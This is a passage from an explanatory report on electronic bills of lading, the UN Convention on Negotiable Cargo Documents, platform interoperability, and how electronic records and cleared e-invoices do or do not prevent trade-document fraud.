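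UNCITRAL's list gives only a rough idea of where an electronic bill of lading is valid. Mauritius is on it, but Trade Treasury Payments indicates that its law covers bills of exchange and that other documents would need further steps. Germany is missing, although the Company of Master Mariners of Australia counts it among the countries that had already given electronic bills of lading the same status as paper. The Dutch government introduced a similar draft law in May 2025. India is also missing, although DCSA counts its 2025 Bills of Lading Act as a step towards digital recognition.

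More countries may follow, since the Commonwealth (2025) has published its own model law, which covers transferable records, for its member countries to adapt.

### The Accra convention

Outside sea transport, most trade has no document that works like a bill of lading. A lorry driver's consignment note or an air waybill generally shows that the carrier has the goods, but handing it over does not transfer a claim to them. The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents in December 2025 to fill this gap. The ICC says the convention creates a new class of document of title, paper or electronic, for goods carried by any means of transport.

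Rwanda and 25 other countries signed the UN Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents in Accra on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda, 25 Other Countries Sign UN Convention On Cargo Trade* (2026). China was among them, according to China Daily's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026). Signing does not bind a country to the convention. It takes effect 180 days after ten countries ratify it, according to TT Club's *Adoption of the United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents*, so it could not be in force before late April 2027.

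Under the convention, exporters far from the sea could borrow against goods on a train. The convention would also give forgers a new target. A forged rail consignment note is of limited use today because it doesn't entitle anyone to the goods, but a bank might lend against a forged negotiable cargo document. The convention allows paper versions, so AI-made forgeries could appear along with the genuine documents.

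### How many bills are electronic

In February 2023 nine large container lines promised to issue half of their original bills of lading electronically within five years and all of them by 2030. DCSA (2023) put the industry's total at about 45 million bills a year, of which 1.2% were electronic in 2021. By November 2025 the share had reached 12.8%, according to DCSA's *Unlocking Digital Trade* (2025). If the total was unchanged, about 39 million bills a year were still on paper.

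DCSA called this "on track", but whether it is depends on the projection. The share grew by roughly 70% to 80% a year from 2021 to 2025, and would reach 100% during 2029 if that rate continued. But the average increase was less than three percentage points a year, which would bring the share to a little over a quarter at the end of 2030. New technologies often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down, and the banks' attitude suggests the slower path is more likely.

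The trade press sometimes quotes a 2024 survey by DCSA, ICC and other industry bodies, in which about half of firms used electronic bills. This is consistent with DCSA's much lower share of bills, because the survey counts a firm as a user even if it issues only one electronic bill a year. Most of these firms also used paper. AJOT, a transport trade paper, reports that the share using both rose from 28.0% in 2022 to 41.7% in 2024, which leaves roughly 8% that used only electronic bills.

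Adoption of electronic bills of lading has been faster where a few large companies trade with each other repeatedly. According to ICC's *Survey shows steady rise of global adoption of electronic Bills of Lading*, four of the largest shippers of dry bulk cargo beat a target of shipping 25% of their iron ore under electronic bills by 2025.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption*, used the 2024 survey to study what keeps firms from using electronic bills. Carriers and shippers that knew more about electronic bills were more likely to use them, but there was no measurable link among banks. Banks cited uncertain regulation (17%), a lack of readiness among the other parties (13%) and partners who still demanded paper (12%). Chen and Li conclude that training would persuade carriers and shippers but would be largely wasted on banks. The survey doesn't quite support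 their conclusion about carriers and shippers, because firms also learn about electronic bills by using them.

GTR's *Digital trade finance* (2026), drawing on interviews with bankers, reports that most of the platforms banks set up have closed. It also reports that few transactions seem to use digital documents even between France, the UK and Singapore, which all have the necessary laws. One observer described "fatigue" among lenders. The law was therefore probably not the only thing keeping trade on paper.

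### Do the platforms connect?

More than a dozen platforms offer electronic bills. Until recently, a bill issued on one could not move to another, so a bank would have had to join them all.

In May 2025 DCSA ran the first live transfer between platforms that used its standards. The Korean carrier HMM issued a bill on a platform called CargoX for a shipment from Brazil to China, and the shipper and consignee used another, edoxOnline. The shipper and consignee were both part of the same company, Suzano. The bill was a straight bill, which names one consignee and is not meant to be passed from buyer to buyer. The pilot showed that a record can move between systems, but it did not test a sale to an unrelated buyer or a bank loan. DCSA acknowledged that slow adoption by platforms and banks had limited the pilot's scope.

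DCSA (2026) announced in June that five platforms (CargoX, edoxOnline, TradeGo, WaveBL and eTEU) had adopted a common framework. A technical standard lets them exchange electronic bills. A Control Tracking Registry records which platform controls each bill, and a legal annex binds users of all five, including those in countries without a suitable law. The ship insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs approved the arrangement. Without their approval, a carrier could be uninsured for a claim over an electronic bill.

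IQAX, which Lloyd's List describes as one of the two largest providers by volume, is not one of the five. DCSA did not publish how many bills had moved between platforms. Pamela Mar, who runs ICC's Digital Standards Initiative, told GTR's *In profile* (2026) that the current system "by design makes true scale difficult". Like the old rulebooks, DCSA's annex cannot bind a creditor or a court in a country that doesn't recognise the record.

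### Frauds that a shared record stops

An electronic bill of lading protects well against the forgery that AI makes easiest, which is editing a carrier's genuine PDF. A trader could still download a copy and have an AI agent change the consignee, but a bank that reads the bill on the platform would not see the altered file.

| Fraud | What an electronic bill changes |
|---|---|
| A trader alters the quantity or consignee on a genuine bill | The bank reads the platform's record, so the altered copy has no effect |
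| A trader pledges two originals of one bill to two banks | Only one bank can control the record |
| A charterer back-dates a bill | The record shows when the charterer created it, and a gap of weeks would stand out |
| A forger invents a bill in a real carrier's name | Nothing, if the bank accepts paper from that carrier |
| A charterer issues two separate bills for one cargo | Very little, because each bill is a valid record |
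| A shipper misstates what is in a sealed container | Nothing |
| A buyer and seller agree on a false price | Nothing, because the price is on the invoice |

The easiest way around an electronic document system is to forge a paper document. A trader could transfer control of a genuine electronic bill for a steel cargo to one bank and offer a second bank a forged paper bill for the same steel. The second bank would have no reason to be suspicious of a paper bill, since seven bills in eight are still on paper. It would discover the forgery only by asking the carrier.

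Because an electronic bill can legally be converted to paper, a forger could also print a bill stating that it replaces an electronic record. The recipient can check by asking the platform whether anyone converted the record, but should ask through its own account in case the forger has built a fake verification page, as the false ship registries did.

Moving bills onto platforms also concentrates risk. BIFA (2025), the British freight forwarders' association, warned that a ransomware attack on a platform could paralyse operations. A criminal with a stolen login might transfer a bill without forging anything, although the platform's log would help investigators trace the transfer.

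### The International Maritime Bureau's objection

Carriers have sometimes overstated the benefits of electronic bills of lading. *MSC commits to achieve 100% Electronic Bill of Lading adoption by 2030*, a trade-paper item on the world's largest container line, lists "zero risk of documentary fraud, forgery or loss" among them.

The Bureau's Cuckney rejects that view, arguing that neither paper nor electronic bills protect a bank against collusion. If information is wrong when first entered, Cuckney argues, an unchangeable ledger will preserve the error. The charterer that inflated the number of steel coils could have typed the same false figures into a platform. Cuckney adds that digital systems may give easier access to people who already have the credentials to look legitimate. GTR likewise notes that traders and freight companies who conspire may be able to get around the protections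 of electronic bills.

The platforms do not appear to have replied to Cuckney directly. The closest thing to a reply is DCSA's description of its registry as a safeguard against duplication and double financing. Guy goes further and writes that the registry means a bill "cannot be duplicated or financed twice". Guy's claim is about what happens to a bill after a carrier issues it, while Cuckney's objection is about whether the bill was true to begin with, so both could be right.

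Guy's claim is also narrower than it appears. The registry tracks bills, so it should prevent two banks from controlling the same one. It would not catch a charterer who issues two bills with different numbers for the same coils, or a seller who transfers the bill to a bank and sells the invoice for the same goods to a factor.

A more persuasive reply would be that a platform's records, like signed invoices, tie each false bill to its issuer, which makes collusion easier to prove. Platforms could also spot two bills for one container on one voyage by comparing container numbers, though the registry DCSA describes does not do this. Such checks would work less well for steel or oil, which traders can divide into any quantity.

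Guy also hopes that data from the bill will flow straight into the invoice, letter of credit and customs declaration without being retyped. An altered document would then stand out because it would no longer match the bill. But a false entry in the bill would also spread to the other documents, and an examiner might be reassured to find that they all match.

### Electronic invoices that the tax office clears

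In most trade-based laundering, the false price is on the invoice, which needs different protection. Many governments now require companies to send invoices as structured data instead of PDFs. The strictest version, called clearance, requires the seller to send the invoice to the tax authority or an approved intermediary, which checks it and returns it with a unique number and a digital seal. Without these, the invoice is not valid for tax purposes.

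If the tap manufacturer clears a $100,000 invoice, a lender can look up its number and confirm that this seller reported this amount for this buyer. An AI-edited copy showing $250,000 would fail the check. An invoice forged in the manufacturer's name would also fail, unless the forger could log in as the manufacturer. A lookup like this might have exposed the invoices that First Brands allegedly inflated in its lists to factors, because the real figures would have been on record with the government.

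Clearance, like a signature, does not prove that the goods exist or that the price is fair. A seller who clears an overpriced invoice would normally owe tax on the higher amount, which discourages some false invoicing. But most countries charge no value added tax on exports, and in a domestic sale the buyer can usually reclaim the tax the seller charged.

After Mexico made cleared invoices compulsory for nearly all businesses more than a decade ago, a market grew up in authentic invoices for goods and services that nobody supplied. Mexicans call the companies that sell them *factureras*. The tax authority publishes a list of thousands of companies it has found to have invoiced for non-existent transactions. In China, businesses issue value added tax invoices through the tax authority's system, but courts still regularly convict people of issuing them for sales that never happened.

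Clearance can still help detect fraud despite these cases. Mexican investigators can find a *facturera* partly because every invoice it issues is in the government's database, and they can compare its sales with its staff and purchases. Italy made electronic invoices compulsory for most sales between businesses in 2019, and European Commission estimates of its uncollected value added tax fell sharply over the next few years. The pandemic and other tax measures probably explain some of that fall, and the estimates mostly capture sales that businesses never reported, which is a different offence from forging an invoice.

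In ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), Ian Pay, head of data analytics and technology at the accountancy body, says that sending invoices directly between systems "essentially eradicates" the risk from AI-generated fakes. The article offers no data for this, and its opening example is a poor fit for the claim. An Australian construction firm paid an invoice for AU$900,000 that came from its supplier's genuine email address, because criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. Direct invoicing would stop a stranger from emailing a convincing PDF, but a criminal inside the supplier's system might be able to send a false invoice through the official channel.

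Pay's claim is plausible when a forger imitates another company and the recipient accepts only invoices from the official system, but not for shell companies, which can register and clear their own invoices. AI could also help them answer a tax officer's questions, as it can with a bank's. Arun Chauhan, a fraud lawyer whom ICAEW quotes, says that within ten minutes someone can use AI to create an email thread agreeing a price.

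Clearance is also weakest in trade between countries. The manufacturer's tax authority may have sealed the tap invoice, but the importer's customs service usually has no direct connection to that authority's database. Some systems, such as Mexico's, let anyone look up an invoice online, but a customs officer would have to know that and take the time. From July 2030, the European Union will require electronic invoices for sales between businesses in different member countries, but this requirement won't cover invoices for taps from outside the EU.
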